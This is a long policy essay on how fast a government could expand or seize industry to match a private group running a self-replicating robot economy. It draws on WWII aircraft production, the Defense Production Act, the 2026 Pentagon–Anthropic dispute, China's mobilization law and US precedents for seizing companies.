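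China is probably the incumbent that could put robots to work fastest. It installs more industrial robots than all other countries combined, makes over half of those itself, and produces most of the world's humanoids. Chinese investment could also speed up robot adoption in slower countries. Brazil's car industry installed 212% more robots in 2025 than the year before, and the International Federation of Robotics thinks investment by Chinese car makers was the most likely reason.

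Rapid robot adoption abroad does much less to help a country match a private group within its own borders. If American firms and agencies did not expand their own capacity, a private American group with $1 trillion of self-replicating industry that doubled yearly would match all the productive capital in the United States in about five years, however many robots China had. The government could buy Chinese robots to catch up, but officials are already investigating robot imports as a security threat and would be reluctant to depend on them. Without those imports, the government would need American industry to move much faster than it does in peacetime.

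## What wartime mobilization shows about a state's speed

American industry has changed much faster in war than in peace. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 95,000 in 1944. The government paid for most of the new factories and kept monthly records of what they made, so this expansion is probably the best measure of how fast a rich state can redirect its industry.

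### Aircraft output from 1940 to 1944

The yearly totals come from *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of official Army Air Forces statistics.

| | Military aircraft | Compared with the year before | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | | |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 3.2 times | 7 months |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 1.8 times | 14 months |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 1.1 times | over 6 years |

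Aircraft output rose almost sixteenfold in four years, doubling about once a year. Planes also became heavier, so the total weight of airframes (aircraft without their engines) rose more than fortyfold, doubling about every nine months, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the service's official history. The industry's floor space grew from 13 million square feet in January 1940 to 175 million in December 1943, doubling roughly once a year.

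Researchers expect an early private loop to grow at that rate too, but aircraft factories did not build more aircraft factories. The government supplied them with steel, tools and workers from the rest of the economy, which grew far more slowly. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, puts the rise in national output between 1939 and 1944 at 52%. Monthly aircraft production peaked in March 1944 and then fell as the military cut its orders. The record is therefore evidence of how quickly a state could commit existing industry to a loop of its own, but not of how fast that loop would then grow.

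### Paying for the factories

President Franklin Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year in May 1940, when American factories could build at most 15,000. The industry had already begun to expand because Britain and France were buying its planes and paying for new production facilities. The Air Forces history estimates that their money helped American production peak as much as a year earlier.

The government's own orders then stalled. In June 1940, Congress cut the profit limit on aircraft contracts from 12% to 8%, and manufacturers refused to sign. Seven weeks after Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had contracts for 33. The companies feared that the emergency would end and leave them with factories nobody needed. In October, Congress replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and let firms deduct the cost of new plants from their taxable income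 over five years instead of sixteen to twenty.

Many firms and banks still thought the risk too high, so the government took it on through the Defense Plant Corporation, a state-owned lender set up in August 1940. The corporation paid for factories, kept ownership, and leased them to companies that could buy them after the war. It financed more than 2,300 facilities worth $9.2 billion, according to American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories*, and often released money within a day of a request. Government money covered 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945.

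The corporation also ordered machine tools before any manufacturer had asked for them, and paid toolmakers 30% in advance. These orders covered nearly half of the machine tools made in the United States from 1941 to 1945. A state that wanted its own self-replicating industry could use the same method, since factories need machine tools to make more machines.

But one official could slow the system down. Jesse Jones, who ran the corporation's parent agency, insisted on negotiating the largest deals himself. His talks with the aluminium monopoly Alcoa took so long that less than 10% of the planned new capacity was ready when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

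The state still became a very large owner of industry within three years. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) estimates that government plants equaled 8% of private manufacturing capital in 1941 and 50% in 1944, so the government's share of all manufacturing capital rose from about 7% to a third.

### Stopping car production

Car makers had the engineers and mass-production experience that aircraft firms lacked, but in 1940 their business was the best it had been since 1929, and they did not want to switch to aircraft. Aircraft firms did not want them as competitors either. When the union leader Walter Reuther proposed using idle car plants to build 500 fighters a day, the car companies answered that only 10% to 15% of their machine tools could make weapons.

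By early 1941, officials had concluded that no car company would convert its existing plants unless all its rivals did the same, so they gave the companies new factories instead. In May they ordered car production cut by 20% from the previous twelve months' level, starting in August. The companies used the notice to stockpile steel and build even more cars. They could afford to outbid weapons makers for materials, and a well-funded private loop could likewise outbid a state trying to match it.

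After Pearl Harbor, the government banned the production of passenger cars and light trucks from the end of January 1942. By June, 66% of the industry's machine tools were being used for war work. The ban applied to every company at once, and it shifted more of the industry to war work in five months than persuasion had in a year and a half.

Full production took much longer. The Air Forces history gives these averages for aircraft plants.

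| | Time to reach full production |
|---|---|
| New assembly plant | 31 months |
| Existing plant switching to another type of plane | 28 months |
| New engine plant | 23 months |
| Car engine factory switching to aircraft engines | about 23 months |
| Expansion of a plant already in production | 21 months |

Converting a car engine factory to make aircraft engines took about as long as building an aircraft engine plant from nothing, because the special machinery took as long to make as a new building. Owning factories gave the car makers staff, suppliers and management, but saved them almost no time here. Across all kinds of plant, conversion was usually somewhat quicker, but the engine case still weakens the sceptic's point about the incumbents' larger base.

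### Rationing steel, copper and aluminium

Factories also competed for materials. At first, officials gave each contract a priority rating, and manufacturers had to fill the highest-rated orders first. No official wanted the blame for a late project, so nearly everything got the top rating, A-1. The government split A-1 into ten grades and later added ratings above it, up to AAA.

The War Production Board, which Roosevelt created in January 1942 to run the war economy, eventually replaced this with the Controlled Materials Plan. Seven agencies, including the army and the navy, told the board how much steel, copper and aluminium they needed. The board compared their requests with the expected supply and gave each agency a monthly allotment. Each agency divided its allotment among its contractors, who passed numbered allotments down to subcontractors and finally to the mills. Anyone who cheated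 could be sent to prison for a year.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, argue that the plan came too late to matter, although many historians have credited it with rescuing the war effort. It became compulsory in July 1943, a few months before munitions production peaked. They think that weapons were slow to arrive in 1942 mainly because factories take time to build, and that markets did much of the coordinating. The construction times above support them. If they are right, better planning might have reduced waste in the United States but not saved much time.

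### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, was the most famous of the new factories. The site was open farmland when construction began in March 1941, according to The Henry Ford's *Map, Ford Motor Company Willow Run Bomber Plant, circa 1942*. This table compares the plant's progress with the growth of a private loop that doubled every year over the same period.

| | Willow Run | Time since construction began | Growth of the loop |
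|---|---|---|---|
| September 1942 | first bombers delivered | 18 months | 2.8 times |
| December 1943 | 1,315 bombers built so far | 33 months | 6.7 times |
| April 1944 | 453 bombers in one month | 37 months | 8.5 times |

The April figure of one bomber every 63 minutes comes from The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. The Air Forces history puts the peak slightly lower, at 428 a month in August. Either way, the plant needed more than three years to reach full output. At its peak, it produced half as much airframe weight a month as the whole German industry did at its own peak.

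Design changes caused much of the delay. Ford's methods depended on making the same thing over and over, but the government kept improving the B-24 bomber in response to combat reports. Each change meant rebuilding part of the assembly line. In September 1943, Air Forces officials seriously suggested that the government take over management of the plant. Robots are changing at least as fast as bombers were, and Tesla gives the same reason for the slow start of its robot line in Fremont. A state that built a huge robot factory too early might have to keep rebuilding it.

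### Synthetic rubber

Synthetic rubber is a better test than Willow Run of how fast a state can create an industry that barely exists, because Willow Run made a plane that another company had already built. In 1941, American firms made 231 tons of general-purpose synthetic rubber, according to the American Chemical Society's history of the programme. By April 1942, Japan had cut off almost all of the US supply of natural rubber.

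The Defense Plant Corporation paid for 51 synthetic rubber plants, and by 1945 they had produced over a million tons. That is about twelve doublings in four years, though the first few were easy because the starting point was so low. The chemistry was also known, since German chemists had developed this type of rubber. Less than two weeks after Pearl Harbor, the main American companies agreed to share their patents and research, so the government got what the sceptic calls technological diffusion among rivals almost at once.

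The United States could have started much earlier. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* notes that many people had foreseen the danger, yet by Pearl Harbor the government had only a small stockpile and few alternative supplies. It blames Jones, among others, for the delay, and finds that the shortage hurt the economy and the military. So even a state that could build an industry in three years lost time by not starting when the risk became clear.

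### What historians dispute

Historian Mark Wilson's *Destructive Creation* (2016) disputes the popular account of wartime mobilization, in which patriotic businessmen saved the country once the government left them alone. Wilson found business records showing that many companies resented wartime regulation, and that industry ran a publicity campaign that praised its own work and played down the government's (UNC Charlotte, *Historian's Book Offers Fresh Look at Business Role in World War II*, 2017). According to Jaworski's (2017) review, Wilson also shows that the state was a demanding customer with a growing force of inspectors and auditors, and that small firms and subcontractors mattered more than most accounts allow.

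The figures for plant finance support Wilson on who took the risk. But the Air Forces history shows that the managers and engineers came mainly from private industry, particularly the car makers. The state could supply money and orders quickly because it did not have to know how to build engines itself. A state facing a private loop could do the same only if other firms had the necessary skill, or if AI could supply it.

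The economist Alexander Field argues that the war made American factories less efficient, even though workers got faster at building any given plane. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023), he calculates that total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, fell by 5.1% a year between 1941 and 1945, so that by the end factories were getting about 18% less from the same inputs. He thinks the main cause was the sudden switch to unfamiliar products, along with shortages, hoarding and stoppages.

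The wartime figures are uncertain because nobody knows how to price weapons that were never sold to the public. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as a B-24. Output per dollar fell if part of that difference was inflation, but not if the B-29 was three times as good. The economist Robert Gordon remains sceptical of Field's result. Field's comparison of 1941 with 1948 is more reliable, because the economy was largely on a peacetime footing in both years, and it still shows a fall of 1.4% a year.

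A productivity loss would hurt a state more than a private group, because the group's factories would already be making robots while the state's were converting from other products. In the earlier example, a loop that reinvests 90% of its output grows at 67% a year. If a state's loop got 18% less output from each dollar of capital, it would grow at 54%. But the loss should shrink with practice. Field argues that most wartime learning was wasted because factories soon stopped making bombers, whereas a self-replicating industry would keep making robots.

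### Drones and munitions since 2022

Ukraine has expanded drone production about as quickly as the United States expanded its wartime production, but drones are a much simpler product. When Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine had a handful of drone makers. Its defence ministry said it bought more than 1.5 million small attack drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. Each costs a few hundred dollars, and hundreds of small firms assemble them, largely from Chinese parts. This is good evidence of how fast a threatened state can expand assembly work, but little evidence of how fast one could expand the supply of motors and chips.

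The United States has been much slower with products that are harder to make. It made about 14,000 standard artillery shells a month in early 2022 and about 40,000 by mid-2025, so output doubled roughly every two years. The army had aimed for 100,000 a month by October 2025. In January 2026, Lockheed Martin agreed to raise production of its newest Patriot interceptor missiles from about 600 a year to 2,000 under a seven-year deal. If that takes the full seven years, output will double about every four years.

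The war with Iran then strained American stocks of interceptors and other munitions, as The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) reported. President Donald Trump invoked the Defense Production Act in June 2026, citing limited capacity and fragile supply chains. Rocket motors, igniters and guidance systems were among the worst bottlenecks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. But his memo only let the defence secretary seek voluntary agreements with companies. That is closer to the persuasion of 1941 than to the car ban of 1942, so it shows little about what the government could do with its full powers.

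### What would carry over to a private company

Of the wartime measures, government finance would probably carry over best to peacetime. Congress authorised the Defense Plant Corporation's leasing model in June 1940, almost eighteen months before the United States entered the war, and firms accepted it because it protected them from loss. A peacetime government could offer robot makers the same terms without declaring an emergency.

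The state would be less sure of having a design to build. Wartime car makers got licences for engines that Rolls-Royce, Pratt & Whitney and Wright had already designed, but a private group trying to stay ahead would not license its robots to the state. The state would have to use another firm's design, which could be months or years behind, or compel the group to hand over its own.

Mobilization also drew on unused labour and factories. Five million Americans were still out of work at the end of 1941, and most aircraft plants had been running little more than one shift a day. This slack helps explain why consumer spending rose during the war even as the government took over much of industry. A state that began at full employment would have to take more from households, at least until robots could make up the difference.

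Agreement about the threat is the condition least likely to hold. Americans argued through 1940 and 1941 about how much danger they faced, even with Germany in control of most of western Europe. Field calculates that barely 5% of defence spending from 1940 to the end of the war came before Pearl Harbor. A fast-growing company that paid its taxes and sold cheap goods would look much less dangerous than Germany did, and there might never be an attack to settle the argument. The slow months before Pearl Harbor are therefore a better guide than the later mobilization to how fast a state would respond to such a company in peacetime.

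### How robots would change the need for workers

Willow Run employed about 43,000 people at its peak, an estimate based on the museum's figure of 15,000 women making up 35% of the staff. Ford had to train them in classrooms at the plant, and many needed housing. Robots would need no housing and could share skills as software, which would remove one of the main limits on wartime production and reduce the state's need for idle workers.

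At first, though, the state would be short of robots instead. Makers shipped about 38,000 humanoids worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, fewer than the number of people who worked at Willow Run. Even if each robot could do the work of two people by running day and night, one plant that size would need more than half of them. The private group would begin with the same shortage, but its head start would give it time to build more.

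Robots would also do less to shorten the other delays. In December 1942, four of the new bomber plants were running at 20% of capacity or less because, although their buildings were in place, they were still starting up. The Air Forces history attributes late deliveries to poor management and to shortages of materials as well as labour. AI might improve the management, but it could not keep a bomber's design from changing while the air force was still learning what it needed.

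### Whether a state could redirect enough industry

To match a $1 trillion private loop after two yearly doublings, a state acting alone would have to redirect about $4 trillion of capital. That is 12% of all American capital and about three-quarters of the $5.4 trillion that American manufacturing uses. At the height of the war, about 40% of manufacturing went into munitions. The same share of manufacturing capital today would be about $2.2 trillion.

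Suppose the government moved that much into its own loop in three equal parts, one at the end of each of the first three years, and each part then doubled yearly. After three years the state's loop would be worth about $5 trillion and the private one $8 trillion, and the ratio would stay the same after that. If the group had started with $100 billion instead, its loop would be worth $0.8 trillion, and the state's would be six times as large. So a mobilization on the scale of the Second World War would be enough to overtake a small group, but not the richest company in Davidson's examples unless the government started sooner, redirected more or had help from other incumbents.

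The comparison assumes that the state and the group start on the same day with the same robots. If the group started earlier, the gap would be wider. If the loop doubled every month, it would grow from $1 trillion to more than all the productive capital in the United States in just over five months. Car makers took about that long to move two-thirds of their machine tools to war work.

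## Legal powers to compel a company to produce

A government that could not build its own self-replicating industry in time might direct the private one without owning it. In the United States, it would probably start with the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. Federal agencies routinely use the act to get their orders filled first, but they have hardly ever used it to make a company take on work it does not want. A state would need that power against a group that kept its robots to itself.

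### Priority for government orders

The US Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to fill national defence orders before its other orders. Agencies do this by giving an order a priority rating. The Defense Department has estimated that it places about 300,000 rated orders a year. The government still pays the normal price, and the company has to pass the rating on to its own suppliers.

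A state building its own loop might gain more from placing rated orders with other companies than from any order to the private group. In 1941, car makers could outbid weapons makers for steel, but today suppliers would have to fill a rated order for copper, transformers or machine tools before the group's order, however much the group offered. But the rating binds only companies within reach of American law, so it would not move the state up the queue at ASML's factory in the Netherlands.

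### Compelled contracts and rationing

The president can also make a company accept a contract and allocate materials, services and facilities on almost any conditions that seem necessary for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls these broader powers largely untested. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the top US military appeals court, who found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals such as aluminium and copper. During the coronavirus pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations used the broader powers to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits.

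Before controlling how a material is distributed across the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting that market. Copper could meet these conditions in a boom. A robot that only one group makes and nobody else can buy fits them less well because it has no civilian market to disrupt.

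Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine would be negligible for a group with $1 trillion, but its managers might worry about prison.

### Money and information

Presidents now use the act most visibly to pay for new capacity, through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. On October 22, 2026, Trump said his administration would invoke it to spend $150 million on raising gasoline and diesel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the administration had already set aside up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants and $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

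To release money for these projects, the president signs a finding that a product is essential to national defence. The act defines national defence broadly, including energy production, critical infrastructure and space. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, a critical essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have turned the act into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. If he is right, a president could easily write a finding about robots. The money might still take months to arrive. Trump signed the finding behind the pipeline grant in April, and the grant came in October.

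The act's funding is also small. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for it since the 2020 budget year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), and the Pentagon asked for $30.4 billion for 2027. That request is less than 1% of the $4 trillion a state would need to match a $1 trillion loop that had doubled twice. It is about the same as the yearly investment in Binder's toy model, in which a robot sector matched the whole American economy after about twelve years. But the Pentagon wants much of the money for chemicals, minerals and munitions.

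The act also lets the president demand information from companies. The Biden administration used it to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests, under an order that Trump has since rescinded. In November 2026, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities, which Newsroom America lists under the act. Officials could use a similar survey to ask a private group how many robots it had and how fast the number was growing. They would need this information before deciding on anything more drastic, and their legal authority to demand it would be fairly firm.

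Companies can also make voluntary agreements under the act, with some protection from competition law. Rival robot makers could agree to share designs, as the rubber companies did after Pearl Harbor. This would help incumbents match the private group even if the group refused to take part.

### An act due to expire on December 11

Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times. The latest renewal, a clause in a stopgap spending act printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moves the expiry date from September 30, 2026, to December 11 and leaves the president's powers unchanged. According to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, the Senate passed the spending act 90 to 6, the House passed it 370 to 48, and it became law on September 2.

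The spending act also stops the Pentagon from using its stopgap money to start producing new items or to raise production rates. So for more than two months, the Pentagon could order a company to put its needs first but could not use that money to start a new robot programme.

The Defense Production Act most recently lapsed in October and November 2025. It also lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush told agencies to rely on older procurement laws instead. A few parts of the act never expire, including the rules on voluntary agreements (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A lapse would therefore weaken the government's position but still leave it some powers.

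Congress may also narrow the act. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend it to 2031 but allow compelled orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. An amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) would limit the president's control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, plus an extension of up to 180 days. In July, the full House approved a renewal to 2031 in its annual defence bill, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*.

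Having to declare a national emergency would not be much of a legal obstacle, because American law does not define the term. But a declaration could be politically difficult if many people still regarded the company as a success.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government came close to using the act's compulsory powers on an AI company in February 2026. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that within 180 days all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

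Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon did not issue a DPA order. In March, it designated the company a supply chain risk to national security under two laws. Trump banned the whole government from using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. These measures punished Anthropic without requiring it to supply anything, so they avoided a court case over what the DPA allows. They were also hard to reconcile with the earlier threat because, as Rozenshtein points out, it is hard to argue both that a company is a security risk and that its product is so essential that the government must have it.

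The courts have disagreed about the designations. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of them and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and was not based on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

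On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that overly restricted AI models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including a review by the full court.

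Neither ruling settles whether the government could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude on the government's terms. The dispute is good evidence that a government can hurt a company long before the courts finish with the case. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. In the seven months between Hegseth's threat and the appeals ruling, a private self-replicating loop that doubled yearly would have grown by half, and one that doubled monthly would have grown to 128 times its original size.

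An order barring military contractors from dealing with a private group could hurt the group even if it had no government contracts to lose, because many makers of chips, machine tools and power equipment also supply the military. Judge Lin blocked such an order against Anthropic, so a government could not count on using one.

### Whether a company must supply what it does not sell

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote his analysis the day after Hegseth's threat. He thinks the government's power to compel a company depends on whether it is asking for a product that already exists. Agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency have claimed the power to require a company to accept a contract for something it does not normally make. Baker disagrees, because the Defense Production Act does not clearly grant that power.

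The companies also benefit because courts have become sceptical of officials who find vast powers in ambiguous laws. The Supreme Court recently relied on this principle when it struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. A Commerce Department regulation also lets companies refuse a rated order for an item they do not supply, unless the department directs otherwise.

How this applies to Claude is open to argument. The government could say that it wanted the same model on different terms, and that the allocation power lets it set those terms. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of its service, so an unrestricted Claude was a product it didn't offer to anyone. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the act applies to AI, thinks neither side would be certain to win. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

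Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to justify, since the result would look like a new product. The government could answer that the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected that attempt in one case. The FBI relied on a much weaker law, so the Pentagon would have a better case. But the Pentagon would face a free-speech objection if courts treat decisions about training a model as expression.

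A company that received such an order would probably obey under protest and ask a court to suspend it, which can happen within days. Baker notes that the threat of an order can be enough to get a company to agree. Anthropic did not agree when threatened, although other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

### Three orders to a robot factory

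The same reasoning can apply to a private group with a robot factory in the United States. The table is a rough reading of the act and its regulations, since no court has ruled on a case like this.

| Order | If the group already sells robots | If it keeps them all |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver robots | firm ground | doubtful |
| Hand over the design files | firm for repair manuals, doubtful for production drawings | doubtful |
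| Stop expanding | barely tested | barely tested |

If the group sold robots, the government could place a rated order for them, and a large order would slow the loop. Suppose the order took half of the loop's output, and the group could not use the payment to buy equally good machines elsewhere. In the earlier example of a loop that reinvests 90% of its output, growth would fall from 67% a year to 31%, and the doubling time would rise from about one year to just over two. The state would also have machines to start its own loop.

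A group that kept its robots off the market would gain some legal protection as well as secrecy. The Commerce Department's regulation also lets a company refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years, an exemption that fits a secretive private loop almost exactly. The department could direct the group to accept the order anyway, but a court might then have to decide whether the act allows it.

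The design files would be worth more to the state than any single delivery of robots, because other firms could use them to build the same robots. The files already exist, so the government would not be asking for new work, as it would if it made Anthropic retrain Claude. The act's definition of materials covers technical information, but only if it is ancillary to the use of a product. That clearly includes repair manuals, but probably not drawings of the machines that make the robots' gearboxes.

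Officials could try to get the drawings through the act's information power instead, but they can use that power only to enforce or administer the act, and they must keep most of what they collect confidential. They might be able to read the drawings but not give them to a rival manufacturer, which would do little to help incumbents.

No part of the act lets the president forbid a company to grow, but the allocation regulations allow orders requiring a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or to stop using certain materials. Barring the group from using copper or transformers in new factories could halt its expansion about as well as the 1942 ban halted car production.

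The government would have trouble justifying an allocation order, though. The regulations reserve allocation for cases where priority orders cannot secure enough supplies for national defence, or where using them would severely disrupt the civilian economy. Fear that a company is becoming too powerful meets neither condition. The government would have a much better argument if the self-replicating industry grew until it strained the supply of copper or electricity, but by then the group running it would be much larger.

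Of the three orders, therefore, only the one for robots that the group already sells clearly has a firm legal basis. The president can no longer use the DPA to take over the factory itself, because Congress let the act's requisition power lapse in 1953. The next section covers other ways of taking possession.

### China's mobilization law

China's National Defense Mobilization Law, in force since 2010, is much clearer about making companies produce something new. Once the state orders mobilization, firms with assigned military production tasks must switch to military products or make more of them. Their suppliers of energy, materials and equipment must serve them first. Local governments can also requisition civilian equipment and sites, and the state can impose controls on industries including energy, telecommunications and trade. The state compensates companies for direct losses.

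The law also requires companies with assigned tasks to prepare in peacetime by keeping the necessary equipment, materials and technology in reserve and training specialist teams. If a firm refuses a military order or a requisition, the government can force it to comply and fine it. An American company could ask a court to suspend an order, but a Chinese company would be unlikely to get help from China's courts, which are not independent of the Communist Party.

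The Chinese law is harder to trigger, at least on paper. The national legislature's standing committee must find a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security before it can order mobilization. If the threat is direct and urgent, the government and the military leadership can act without waiting for the committee and report to it at the same time. Under the DPA, an American president could currently place a rated order for robots without any such threat.

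That difference probably matters little in practice, because the Chinese government has many other ways to control a company. In November 2020, regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. They then made it restructure its business, and they did not need the mobilization law for either step.

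## Seizure, public ownership and what the state would actually obtain

The Defense Production Act no longer lets an American president take over a factory, but a few other laws do, under narrow conditions. The government has also been acquiring shares in companies by agreement. If it took over a private self-replicating industry by either route, it would then have to run the factories, and it might have the machines without the AI, passwords and suppliers that kept them working.

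### From a few shares to full ownership

A state can take a company by degrees. The table runs from the mildest form to the strongest.

| Form of taking | What the state gets | What the owners keep |
|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | some of the shares, with their profits and votes | control and most of the profits |
| Golden share | a veto over certain decisions | nearly everything else |
| Temporary possession | command of the plant | legal title, and payment for the plant's use |
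| Full nationalization | ownership | whatever compensation the law requires |

A minority stake would barely change a private group's relative share. If the state took 5% of a loop that doubled every year, the owners' remaining 95% would be worth as much as the original whole after 27 days. Taking half would set them back one year, though it would also give the state enough votes to block their plans. A stake would not give the government any robots with which to start its own loop.

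A golden share could restrain the loop more, if its terms covered expansion. The US government obtained one in US Steel as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. The share lets the government veto plant shutdowns and certain other decisions, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The Cato Institute's *Uncle Sam, Shareholder* describes how the administration stepped in when US Steel planned to pause production at its Granite City works in Illinois. To hold back a private loop, the state would instead need a veto over new factories, or over how much of its output the group reinvested.

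### The American government's shareholdings

By November 2026 the US government owned stakes in 40 companies, according to Klaassen's *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026). The best known is its 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, which made it the company's largest shareholder in August 2025. The deal was worth $8.9 billion, much of it in grants that the government had already promised Intel. Klaassen regards the stakes as bids for control, unlike the rescues of failing companies in past crises.

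The US government's corporate stakes are small beside a self-replicating industry. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) counted $26.7 billion in 30 deals by July, less than 1% of the $4 trillion that a $1 trillion loop would be worth after two doublings. Fortune found that the government had published no consolidated list of its holdings. The Intel stake had by then risen to $42 billion, so the government has at least shown that it can buy into an industry before the price goes up.

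The legal basis for some of these deals is uncertain. *National Security and the New Command Economy* (Eichensehr and Deeks, 2026) calls the government's recent interventions unusual and "occasionally illegal". Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* predicts a lawsuit if President Trump regularly makes companies hand over shares in return for contracts, permits or licences. A state would have to use that kind of pressure to get a stake in an unwilling private group.

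Congress could strengthen or weaken the policy. DeHaven (2026) reported disapprovingly in *Senate NDAA Would Give the Pentagon an Equity Portfolio* that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee appeared ready to write into law the Pentagon's power to take equity stakes. Fortune (2026) noted in August that Democrats could hold hearings and subpoena witnesses about the stakes if they won either chamber, and they won both in November.

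### Talks about shares in AI companies

In June 2026, Trump confirmed that his administration was considering stakes in the leading AI developers. White House officials had talked with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year about the company donating shares to a fund that might pay dividends to American households (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Senator Bernie Sanders went much further, proposing a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the top AI companies (Axios, 2026, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*).

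By July the government stake under discussion was 5% of OpenAI, and the company wanted other American developers to offer similar stakes, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, that stake was worth $42.6 billion. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) called the conversations very preliminary. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reported that no other developer had agreed to take part and that the plan might need an act of Congress.

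Owning a stake in a company could make the government less willing to restrain it. Axios calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give officials a financial reason to help it grow. A treasury that owned part of a private self-replicating industry would gain, at least on paper, each time the industry doubled in size.

In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), Mike Masnick describes Trump as using the talks to demand a cut in return for not attacking the companies. The timing gives him some support. Shortly before the 5% figure became public, OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Anthropic had suspended access to its most advanced models because the government ordered it to keep them from foreign nationals, though the order was lifted within days. Officials could evidently delay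 a product without owning shares in the company that made it.

### Soldiers at Montgomery Ward

During the Second World War, the US government temporarily seized companies more than four dozen times in labour disputes, usually firms that made war materials, according to Lawfare. The most controversial case involved Montgomery Ward, a mail-order retailer whose chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to obey the government's labour board. In April 1944, President Roosevelt ordered the commerce secretary to take over its Chicago headquarters. Two days later, soldiers carried Avery out of the building.

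The Commerce Department ran the company only in name, according to the American Heritage Center's *Defiance and Consequences* (2018). While a judge was still considering whether the seizure was legal, the employees finished a union election and went back to work. On May 9 Commerce Secretary Jesse Jones, whose slow negotiations had earlier delayed the aluminium plants, returned the company to its managers.

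Avery kept resisting, so Roosevelt tried again. On May 20 he ordered the army to take a Montgomery Ward factory in Springfield, Illinois, that was equipped to make war goods (Roosevelt 1944, *Executive Order 9443*). In December he ordered a wider seizure, according to *FDR seizes control of Montgomery Ward*.

The government asked a federal court to uphold its December seizure of Montgomery Ward. The wartime law covered plants equipped for manufacturing, production or mining, and according to the opinion in *United States v. Montgomery*, manufacturing was a minor part of the company's business. A federal judge ruled against the government in January 1945, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in June. A private loop could not use Montgomery Ward's defence that the law did not cover its business, because the loop would consist almost entirely of factories.

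### Truman and the steel mills

President Truman had no such law when he seized most of the country's steel mills on April 8, 1952, hours before a strike that he believed would endanger American troops in Korea. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ended the seizure in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). The majority held that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to take private property, and that Truman had it from neither. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize plants in labour emergencies.

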